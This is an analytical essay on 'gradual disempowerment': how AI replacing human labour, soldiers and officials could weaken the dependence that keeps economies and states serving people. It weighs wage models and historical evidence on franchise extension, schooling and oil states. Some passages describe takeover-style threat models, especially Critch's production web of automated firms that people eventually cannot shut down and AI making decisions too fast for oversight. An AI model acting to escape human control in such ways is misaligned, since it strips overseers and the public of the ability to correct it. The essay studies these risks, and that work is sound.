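Marx's *Capital Volume One* describes the struggle over the Factory Acts, which began to limit children's working hours effectively in 1833. Some English mill owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of rivals who broke it. A mill that runs ten hours is at a disadvantage against one that runs twelve, so these owners wanted the government to enforce the limits.

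But other owners lobbied to lower the age at which the law stopped treating workers as children, and in 1835 the government proposed reducing it from 13 to 12, though the House of Commons refused. Many owners then campaigned against the Ten Hours Act of 1847, which limited the hours of women and of workers aged 13 to 18. They wrote petitions in their workers' names, and the workers later testified that employers had extorted their signatures. One cotton mill owner, Eskrigge, asked a factory inspector to approve a shift system that would evade the limits. The inspector refused. Eskrigge then sat as a magistrate in the trial of another mill owner who had adopted the same system, acquitted him, and introduced it in his own mill.

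Owners also argued that the shift system was the only way to preserve Britain's industrial supremacy under the new law. If foreign mills would have taken their customers, the dilemma still existed between countries, and an Act of Parliament couldn't solve it. Historians can check this by looking at British exports after the law took effect. But foreign competition would not explain the forged consent of the workers or Eskrigge's conduct on the bench. These owners were working together to shape the rules, and Cordelli doubts that investors can act jointly in this way.

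The workers had much less choice. Most of the men who worked more than ten hours told the factory inspector Leonard Horner that they would prefer shorter hours even for lower pay. They said anyone who refused the long hours would be replaced, because so many people were out of work. A spinner who refused might have lost his whole income, while an owner who ran shorter hours might have lost some profit. So the same competition can force one person's decision while leaving another room to choose.

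Both views can be true because they often concern different decisions. A manager may have some freedom over wages, and a founder with most of the votes may have more. Neither can choose how much the whole economy invests, and even a central bank can influence that only roughly. Owners who can't change an industry's standards alone may still be able to block a law that would change them for everyone. If competition from B really would have bankrupted A for running only ten hours a day, that excuses A's owner for running twelve, but not for signing a petition against the ten-hour law.

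## Why do gradual-disempowerment accounts say that institutions serve people?

Mill owners in the 1840s could replace a spinner who refused to work long hours, but they couldn't run a mill without spinners. Gradual-disempowerment accounts start from this kind of dependence, which AI could remove without anyone planning it.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument, which has six steps:

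1. The economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
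5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The first claim seems to contradict Chiang, who thinks companies already behave like the AI in doomsday stories. Kulveit and colleagues call today's systems "fairly aligned", meaning that they "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". They use "fairly" to mean "to a fair degree", and add in a footnote that the systems don't satisfy everyone's preferences completely. In the same footnote, they decline to argue "whether or not these systems are ethical or just".

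Chiang's complaint about Uber's car loans is therefore compatible with the first claim. He compares companies with a person who stops to ask whether a plan is a good idea, while Kulveit and colleagues compare present institutions with ones that don't need people. By the second standard, even Uber serves people quite well, since it has to offer its drivers enough to keep them driving.

Gradual-disempowerment accounts offer little evidence that the systems are fairly aligned. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing careers, gives some evidence, noting that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. These gains support the first claim on average, though many people may still have done badly. They don't explain why institutions have served people, which is the subject of the second claim.

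### Explicit and implicit alignment

When customers boycott a clothing brand or nurses go on strike, they are deliberately pressuring an institution to change, which is explicit alignment. Implicit alignment doesn't require anyone to intend it. A company that needs healthy, educated workers gains from good clinics and schools, even if its managers care about neither.

Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more and is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes it hard to test. The closest thing to a test is the rentier state, which gets most of its money from rents such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens.

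Explicit alignment also relies on implicit alignment. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. Voting depends less directly on people's economic usefulness, but an election changes little unless officials and soldiers act on the result.

### Workers and customers

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for work about 60 percent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that people drive most of both demand and supply. The percentages overlap because one breaks GDP down by spending and the other by income. Most customers get their money by working, so if pay disappeared and nothing replaced it, consumer spending would fall too. Firms would then produce for whoever still had money, as in the bread-and-computing example.

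But people could also live on dividends or government payments. Consumer spending might then stay at 70 percent while pay fell to 5 percent. When the labour share falls, people lose one source of influence, but they don't necessarily get poorer.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to replace people mainly because of competition, since a company that insists on human oversight may be slower than its rivals. Firms can also copy a trained AI system cheaply, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Expectations can speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do all translation, fewer will train as translators. A publisher that wants a human translator ten years later may then have to use AI, even if a person would have done the job better.

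People would also lose some of their explicit control. Industries that many workers refuse to join on moral grounds could use AI instead, and unions could no longer stop production by striking.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

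The first can lead to the second through the prices of scarce things such as land. Suppose a household's income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 while the economy grows a hundredfold. The household can buy twice as many cheap manufactured goods. But if rents rise in line with the economy, a home that cost $15,000 a year to rent will cost $1.5 million, because a data centre operator can pay that much for the land.

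If the landlord who collects that rent is human, then not everybody has lost out. For people as a whole to become powerless, AI systems would have to own the resources or control them in practice. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI might make too many economic decisions, too quickly, for people to oversee. That claim is much more speculative than the claim that firms will replace workers when it is cheaper.

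### When would the labour share fall to zero?

To show how automation could affect pay, Kulveit and colleagues adapt a model from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by complexity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. Until it arrives, machines can do any task below some threshold of complexity, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

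A much simpler economy works in a similar way. Suppose that a meal takes one hour of cooking and one hour of serving, and that workers can supply 100 hours in total:

| | Machine hours | Meals | Wage per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 50 | ½ meal | 100% |
| A few machines can cook | 50 | 75 | ½ meal | 67% |
| Many machines can cook | 300 | 100 | 1 meal | 100% |
| The same machines can also serve | 300 | 200 | ½ meal | 25% |
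| Far more machines can do both | 9,900 | 5,000 | ½ meal | 1% |

When there are few machines, some people still cook, so an hour of work is worth no more than an hour of machine time. Once machines do all the cooking, every worker serves, and one more hour of serving produces a whole extra meal. Employers compete for workers, and the wage doubles. The labour share returns to 100 percent, but only because this example has more machines than anyone can use, so their owners earn nothing from them. When machines can also serve, output doubles but the wage halves. After that, extra machines add meals without raising wages, and the labour share falls toward zero.

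Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If some human tasks will always be too complex for machines, and enough of them remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save. One of their simulations assumes that full automation takes twenty years and another assumes five, based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's guess about when AGI will arrive. In these simulations, the economy grows about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual case while wages collapse.

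Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run under two premises. AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to replace them with computing. The labour share can then be no higher than

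human compute / (human compute + machine compute),

where human compute is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work.

This describes a distant limit. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second or more, and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains would then have at least 8,000 times the computers' capacity, and the formula would allow a labour share above 99.9 percent. The limit would come sooner if AI could do human work with much less computing than a brain seems to use.

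### Why wages could still be high

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. In the meals example, people who cook and serve for themselves make half a meal an hour, so the wage never falls below that.

But workers also earned half a meal when they had no machines at all. They earned twice that when machines did the cooking and people still had to serve. Restrepo starts from an economy without any computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from working alongside capital. That is why Restrepo can promise workers a gain from a change that Korinek and Suh describe as a collapse. Today's workers earn much of their pay by using expensive equipment, so Restrepo's guarantee is less comforting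 than it sounds.

Pay could still grow if AI also speeds up science, because an hour of human work would then produce more. In Restrepo's equations, wages rise in that case but more slowly than output, so workers could lose relative economic power without becoming poor. For example, if pay doubled every twenty years and the economy doubled every five, after forty years workers would earn four times as much, but labour's share of income would have fallen from 50 percent to 0.8 percent.

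The guarantee fails if anything besides computing and human skill is scarce. People who leave to live without AGI still need land and energy, and they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh find that fixed resources such as minerals could instead stop growth and make wages fall further. Kulveit and colleagues use the same kind of scarcity to explain how people could lose access to necessities.

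Both models also depend on what customers accept. Korinek and Suh allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, which a society might reserve for people. If there are enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, and he asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best diagnosis because it came from a machine. His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for priests, since a worshipper may care that the priest is human as well as how well he performs.

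Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praise his definition of AGI for making the question precise, and call the result "a possible — and radical — future". They also highlight his point that wages adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power holds automation back, but can drop abruptly if firms have computing power to spare and are waiting for AI to become capable enough.

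### The state and the intelligence curse

Governments depend on people for more than votes. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a state that taxes wages has a reason to build schools and roads, because they make its taxpayers more productive. It needs soldiers and police, who come from the population they control and may refuse to fire on it. It also needs officials, who can question or delay orders. Even a dictator has to keep enough of these people on his side.

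With AI, governments could tax AI companies instead of wages, use drones and automated surveillance for much of the work of soldiers and police, and have software apply the rules. They would have reasons to do so, since a rival state might gain a military advantage by automating first, and software that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

The change might look like good government at first, because crime could fall and services could improve while elections went on as before. But politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and a state that could predict protests would have less reason to fear them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment too. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance or a threat.

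*The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), focuses on the motives of those in power. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power. For example, Silicon Valley technology companies have offered their staff free meals and laundry because skilled workers could leave for a competitor. If AI did the work, the companies would have no reason to offer these perks or to hire the workers.

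The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly. A ruler who can sell oil depends less on taxing an educated population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it doesn't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent.

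Norway is rich and democratic, so a state with oil money can still serve its people. Drago and Laine credit the strong institutions Norway had built before it found oil, and they think few countries could do the same. The theory that institutions serve people because they depend on them therefore has to allow for exceptions.

The Intelligence Curse also disputes the idea that demand for human workers will protect people. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but states fund schools partly because educated children grow up to pay more tax, and that reason disappears if nobody will employ them. Nostalgic jobs that ordinary people pay for out of their wages would also lose their funding if those wages disappeared.

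*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, says that inequality between people is not its main concern. If everyone owned an equal share of the data centres, that inequality would be solved, but institutions might still run without needing any of the owners. Drago and Laine expect the powerful to remain human at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that even powerful people could lose control, because a minister who can't follow what the government's AI systems are doing is not really in charge of them.

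### Companies that sell to one another

If few people earn wages, it is unclear whom companies would sell to. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, answers with a story about companies that mostly trade with each other. In the story, technology firms release software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, property and utilities start trading mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster that way. Soon they can get everything they need from within the group, which Critch calls the production web.

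At first people do well. The companies give their former workers generous retirement packages and sell many goods very cheaply. The low prices also make the companies hard to challenge in court, because American competition cases depend mainly on showing harm to consumers. Boards of directors begin to wonder whether the companies serve people or only keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. Its factories eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

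Alexander's story about a battery company has a similar plot. Critch adds the idea of a process that keeps going no matter who carries out each step. In his example, a group walking to a restaurant carries on if one person wanders off, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. He retells the production web story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and it ends the same way. If he is right, fixing or closing one company would achieve little, and people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

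The story has the same gap that Alexander saw in his own, because human owners would receive the profits and could spend them on clean water. Critch partly fills the gap by saying that the companies' real goals lie in opaque software that someone trained to run a business well. But then the disaster would happen only if the AI failed to pursue its owners' goals, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Kulveit and colleagues want to show that people could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. A defender of Critch can reply that each company's directors might tell its AI to consult them less often, because consultation slows the company down. No single instruction would be a mistake for the company, but the directors would gradually lose track of what they owned.

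### How one failure leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it would be enough for people to use one institution to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money.

In gradual-disempowerment accounts, the influence institutions have on each other can do harm as easily as good. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislators and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If the state pays everyone an income, people are protected from the labour market but depend on the state, which could threaten to stop the payments. Each institution also faces its own pressure to use AI, so the one meant to fix the problem may itself be coming to need people less.

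The third reason matters most. If the links between the systems are neutral, a well-functioning state could improve the economy as easily as a failing economy could corrupt the state. The paper's pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the pressures in all the systems pushing in the same direction.

This is hardest to judge for culture. Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs and customs as spreading from person to person, and argue that an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology alive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023. People wrote about it online, the articles became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same personality. The harm was small, though, and people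 did much of the spreading.

### Has it started?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to measure disempowerment, including AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, the amount of popular culture people still create, and the complexity of new laws.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the process. In the model, governments attend to whatever crisis is most visible, hand more decisions to AI to save time, and lose the experts they would need to take those decisions back. People pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 if there are formal ways to contest the AI's decisions. These estimates come from equations rather than observations of governments, so they show what follows if Sahoo's assumptions are right.

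The labour share is easier to track because the US government publishes it every quarter. It was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. In the third quarter it was 1.6 percent (a little under one percentage point) lower than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

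This series leaves out farms and government, so it can't be compared directly with the 60 percent of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite and describe as remarkably stable for over a century. The narrower series is less stable, averaging 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 55.5 percent since the start of 2020, according to Scheid (2026).

Much of the fall in workers' share came before today's AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factories to cheaper countries, and lists AI only as a possible recent cause. The figures therefore aren't evidence that AI has begun to disempower anyone. But they show that workers' share can shrink by a sixth in 26 years while companies still need workers, since American businesses still pay their workers more than half the value of their output.

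## Do states serve people only because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that institutions have stayed aligned with people "only because of the necessity of human participation". Their chapter on states makes the weaker claim that dependence on people creates most of the alignment. If "only" is right, a state that no longer needed people would have no lasting reason to serve them. But elections, courts or ordinary decency might keep such a state serving people if dependence is one reason among several.

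### Soldiers and taxpayers

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, his account of how European states came to depend on their subjects, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) compares early states to protection rackets. A gangster charges shopkeepers for protection against dangers that he partly creates. Similarly, kings started wars and then taxed people for defending them against the enemy. Tilly thinks that "coercive and self-seeking entrepreneurs" describes these rulers better than any story about a social contract.

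But a king at war needed men, money and food, and people resisted handing them over. Rulers therefore bargained, accepting limits such as courts and assemblies in return for taxes. They could seldom avoid bargaining, because a ruler who couldn't raise an army might lose his territory to one who could. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

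Tilly contrasts this history with that of countries that became independent in the twentieth century. Many of them received weapons and training from a foreign power, so their armies didn't have to bargain with local taxpayers. He thinks those armies faced fewer limits as a result. A government that could buy drones and the software to fly them would be in a similar position.

Dependence doesn't always lead to bargaining, however. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made surviving workers more valuable to landlords. English landlords tried to hold wages down by law but failed, and serfdom died out there. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually tied peasants to the land more tightly than before. Slaveholders also depended on the people they enslaved. Workers gain from being needed when they can refuse, leave or fight back. Otherwise,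 the people who need them may use force.

### The vote as a promise

In the nineteenth century, the rich men who controlled European parliaments gave the vote to poorer men, who could then vote to tax the rich. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did this to prevent revolution. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists the paper among the work on institutional change that helped Acemoglu and Robinson win a Nobel prize.

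Fear alone doesn't explain why the rich gave away votes when they could have given away money. The explanation is that the poor had no reason to believe the money would continue. Suppose a worker earns £10 a year. She would have £14 if the government taxed the rich heavily, and £12 after a revolution, which would destroy some of the country's wealth. The rich can stay in power and pay her the extra £4 in dangerous years, but they will stop once the danger has passed. Her average income then depends on how often workers are able to threaten a revolt:

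| Workers can threaten revolt in | Rich stay in power and pay when threatened | Revolution | Workers get the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year out of 10 | £10.40 | £12 | £14 |
| 8 years out of 10 | £13.20 | £12 | £14 |

If workers can seldom threaten a revolt, they have reason to revolt when they can, unless the rich give them the vote and with it lasting control over taxes. If they can threaten one most of the time, the rich will have to keep paying them, so workers can believe a promise of future payments and the rich can keep power. In the model, well-organised workers may therefore have to wait longer for democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe but got Bismarck's welfare programme decades before it got a democratic government.

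Their historical evidence comes mainly from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. When the prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots broke out in London's Hyde Park in 1866, and a reform the next year raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives gave way on democracy in November 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany.

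A politician who wants reform also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of revolution, since that may be the best way to persuade colleagues who don't care about fairness. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) suggest that reform happens because much of the elite gains from it. Politicians who need many voters' support can't win by handing favours to a few, so they offer things everyone can use, such as clean water. Wealthy people in Victorian cities wanted clean water too, because cholera could spread from poor districts to rich ones.

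Women's suffrage fits the theory badly. British suffragettes bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the suffragettes posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute votes for women mostly to changing attitudes. Many politicians cited women's work in the First World War as a reason to give them the vote, which would support the dependence premise. But the law of 1918 gave the vote only to women over 30, and many of the women who had worked in munitions factories were younger.

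### Schools that taught obedience

Kulveit and colleagues also present mass schooling as a result of dependence, because states needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. But the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 study they cite, thinks rulers wanted schools mainly to prevent rebellion. In Europe and Latin America, most growth in primary schooling came before democracy. Paglayan compared enrolment in 40 countries between 1828 and 2015 and estimated that a civil war eventually raised primary enrolment by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 20 percent before the war. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government concentrated its new schools in provinces that had rebelled.

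Paglayan argues that frightened elites built schools to teach children to obey. Frederick II of Prussia wanted country children to learn enough morality not to steal or murder, but he worried that if they learned too much, they would run off to the cities and want to become clerks.

The study supports the claim that rulers respond to people who can cause trouble, but weakens the claim that they do so by giving people what they want. Children who learned to read may still have benefited from school. A government that could prevent unrest more cheaply, for instance with automated surveillance, would have less reason to provide even schooling.

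The United States followed a different path. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a review of Paglayan's later book, notes that almost all white men there could already vote when the movement for public schools began in the 1830s. After the Civil War, newly enfranchised Black Americans pressed southern states to set up school systems. In these cases people used their votes to get schools, so explicit alignment is at least part of the explanation.

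### The dispute over oil

Rentier states that live on oil come closer to an experiment. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997 and checked whether a country's reliance on oil exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

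A country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. The dependence premise predicts this difference because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers, while a mine or an oil field can enrich a government with few workers.

Ross found only modest support for the idea that oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary. Countries that relied more on taxing people and companies were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. He also cites the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the region had provoked revolts but not demands for democracy.

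Comparing countries is also difficult because Saudi Arabia, for example, differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past, a method called country fixed effects. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, took this approach with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals hold democracy back. Among 53 countries that relied on such resources, higher resource income was associated with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

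Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One is that a country can become more democratic after finding oil and still be less democratic than it would have been without it. For example, an oil state's democracy score might rise from 20 to 30 out of 100 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. Comparing the oil state only with its own past would suggest that oil did no harm.

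Andersen and Ross also object that governments received little of the oil money until the 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and for decades afterwards a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate the two cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 those without much oil did so more than twice as often.

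This is better evidence for the dependence premise than Ross's original result. The countries had oil before and after the 1970s, but their politics diverged only once their governments controlled the money. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove government control was the cause, and much else changed around 1980.

The effect also looks small. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, or by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Oil explains an estimated 3 percent of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. Treisman's *Oil and Democracy in Russia* similarly finds that even a large rise in mineral income has only a minor effect on politics in countries that already have an oil industry. Ross's *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) argues that oil helps authoritarian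 governments survive, a narrower claim than he made in 2001. This claim is consistent with democracies finding oil and staying democratic.

### Norway, Botswana and Qatar

Norway is the usual example. Ross's 2001 estimates fit it fairly well, because they imply that oil harms democracy less in rich countries. In a country of 20 million people, oil exports worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if people earned $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if they earned $8,000.

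Botswana is harder to explain this way. van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, counts it alongside Norway as a success, but at independence in 1966 it was among the world's poorest countries and had about 12 kilometres of paved road. Prospectors found diamonds soon afterwards. By the 1990s the country relied more heavily on non-fuel minerals than any other in Ross's data, yet it had held regular elections throughout. Their hardest test came only in 2024, when the party that had governed since independence lost and gave up power. Some economists credit Botswana's traditional village assemblies, where people could criticise their chiefs, so Drago and Laine's point about strong institutions may apply to poor countries as well.

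Oil may even help democracy in some places. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American countries with oil were on average more democratic than their neighbours without it. Dunning argues that the rich have less to fear from poor voters when oil revenue can pay for schools and clinics. AI might have the same effect if the government collected the revenue from it, but if the revenue belonged to a small group of owners, they would have more to lose from a democratic vote.

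Qatar shows that a state may neglect the people whose work it needs most. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do nearly all the private-sector work. They can't vote or form unions, and the government can send them home. Qatari citizens, whose labour matters far less to the economy, pay no income tax and have free health care and well-paid government jobs. The ruling family may look after citizens for reasons unrelated to their work, either because it shares kinship and religion with them or because they are the people most able to overthrow it.

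### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries spend large sums on people who have stopped working. Public pensions cost the average OECD country about 8 percent of its national income. Pensioners' votes probably don't fully explain this spending. The economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than dictatorships with similar incomes and populations.

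Governments may also pay pensions to satisfy workers, who expect to grow old and would otherwise have to support their parents. Pensioners would then benefit because the state depends on their children. Or people may think old people shouldn't starve. Spending figures can't separate these motives, since both lead to the same payments.

Disabled people have won rights despite having little economic power. In 1977, disabled protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the US government signed anti-discrimination rules that it had delayed for years. The protesters could embarrass the government in front of voters even though they couldn't threaten to stop production, and sympathisers brought them food.

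The worst case on record is Nazi Germany, which judged disabled people by whether they could work and complained in its propaganda about what they cost. Between January 1940 and August 1941, it murdered about 70,000 of them in gas chambers. Hitler halted the gassings after a Catholic bishop denounced the killings from the pulpit and relatives began to protest, but doctors went on killing patients by other means. The regime had no use for the victims, but it was at war and needed the cooperation of people who cared about them.

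Pensions and disability rights therefore show that states can serve people they don't need, but all of these states still needed other people. A government that needed no workers or soldiers might treat everyone as well as these states treat pensioners, but it wouldn't depend on any group that could insist it continue.

### Whose wishes become policy

States don't serve everyone equally even now. In the best-known US study of this, published in 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each was adopted within four years. They compared the influence of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile (a household income of about $146,000 in 2012) and organised interest groups.

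Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and 45 percent of the time when four fifths did. Once they controlled for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, the wishes of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

Ordinary Americans could still often get what they wanted. The political scientists J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 percent of issues. On the remaining 185 issues, the affluent won 53 percent of the time. If each side had been equally likely to win, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly half the time. Another critic, Omar Bashir, argued that when two groups agree so often, the statistical method can miss the influence of one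 of them.

Counting majorities has its own weakness, because it ignores how large they are. If 51 percent of middle-income people and 90 percent of affluent people want a tax cut, the two groups count as agreeing, even though support is much higher among the affluent. There is fairly good evidence that policy follows affluent opinion, but much weaker evidence that ordinary voters have no influence of their own.

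People at the 90th percentile of income are often doctors, engineers or managers, and households like theirs pay a large share of income tax. Governments may listen to these professionals because they need their work and taxes, as the dependence premise suggests. They may also listen because professionals donate to campaigns or went to university with politicians. In either case, many ordinary Americans get what they want partly because professionals want the same thing. If AI took over professional work, ordinary Americans could lose allies the government now listens to.

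### Governments and investors

In a market economy, the state also depends on people who decide whether to invest. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that a government can forbid a company to pollute but can't order it to build a factory, so it has to make building one attractive. If a law makes investors pessimistic, they build less, unemployment rises, and voters may blame the government. Investors don't have to meet or threaten anyone for this to happen, since each is only avoiding a bad investment. Lindblom thought this gives business a privileged position that no other group has.

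Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the logic of this argument with a mathematical model in 1988. They found that a government can tax owners heavily without reducing investment if it taxes only the profit they take out to spend. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit and can earn 10 percent by reinvesting it. With a 40 percent tax on whatever she takes out, she can spend £60 now or £66 next year. Waiting still gives her 10 percent more, as it would without the tax.

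But if she pays no tax this year and expects to pay it next year, she can spend £100 now or £66 later, so she will take the money out. A party that promises to tax owners could therefore reduce investment before it passes any law. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that investors constrain governments most while policy is changing, and less once a well-designed tax is in place.

A government that did not need most people's work would probably still depend on investors, unless it owned the data centres. If AI companies paid most of its taxes, it would have more reason to keep their owners satisfied.

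### Only, largely or partly?

States serve people partly because they need them. Dependence on taxpayers and soldiers and fear of revolt clearly influenced what many governments did. But need is not the only reason. Botswana's government held elections although it could fund itself from diamonds, and British women won the vote without threatening a revolution.

Whether "largely" is right depends on what it means for a state to need people. If it means needing their labour and taxes, the evidence is fairly weak, since oil has had only a small measured effect and Qatar treats its citizens better than the workers it relies on. The case is much stronger if "need" includes the ability of soldiers to refuse orders, of crowds to make a country ungovernable, and of useful people to speak up for others. But with a meaning that broad, almost any concession can count as evidence of dependence, so it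 is hard to say what would prove the theory wrong.

As Drago and Laine note, an oil state still needs soldiers and officials, so it is an imperfect model of an automated one. Iran's shah had enormous oil revenues and one of the largest armies in the region. In late 1978, striking oil workers stopped most of the country's production, and in February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, which ended the monarchy. If machines had run the oil fields and the army, neither the strike nor the soldiers' refusal to keep fighting could have brought the government down. Judging by oil states may therefore lead us to underestimate what automation could do.

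In another respect, oil states may make the danger look greater than it is for established democracies. Many were already authoritarian when the money arrived, and Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. But the judges, police officers and civil servants in those democracies were people who could have refused an illegal order, so the fact that Norway stayed democratic is less reassuring about a state that has replaced such officials with software.

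## Do these accounts support or displace critiques of capital?

A government that replaced its soldiers and officials with software would still depend on the software's suppliers. The theory of gradual disempowerment therefore leads back to an older dispute about capital. A critique of capital is any argument that private ownership of productive assets, or production for profit, is itself a source of harm or domination. Kulveit and colleagues share several premises with such critiques but say much less about owners. Critics of capitalism disagree about whether warnings about disempowerment help their cause.

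### Common ground

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit by replacing people to spend part of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which will make it easier to replace more people. AI companies already have reason to resist some regulation for the sake of future profits. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Leggett's argument that the corporate market is already misaligned. He complains that American corporations share people's right to political speech but aren't restrained by human morality or human law as people are.

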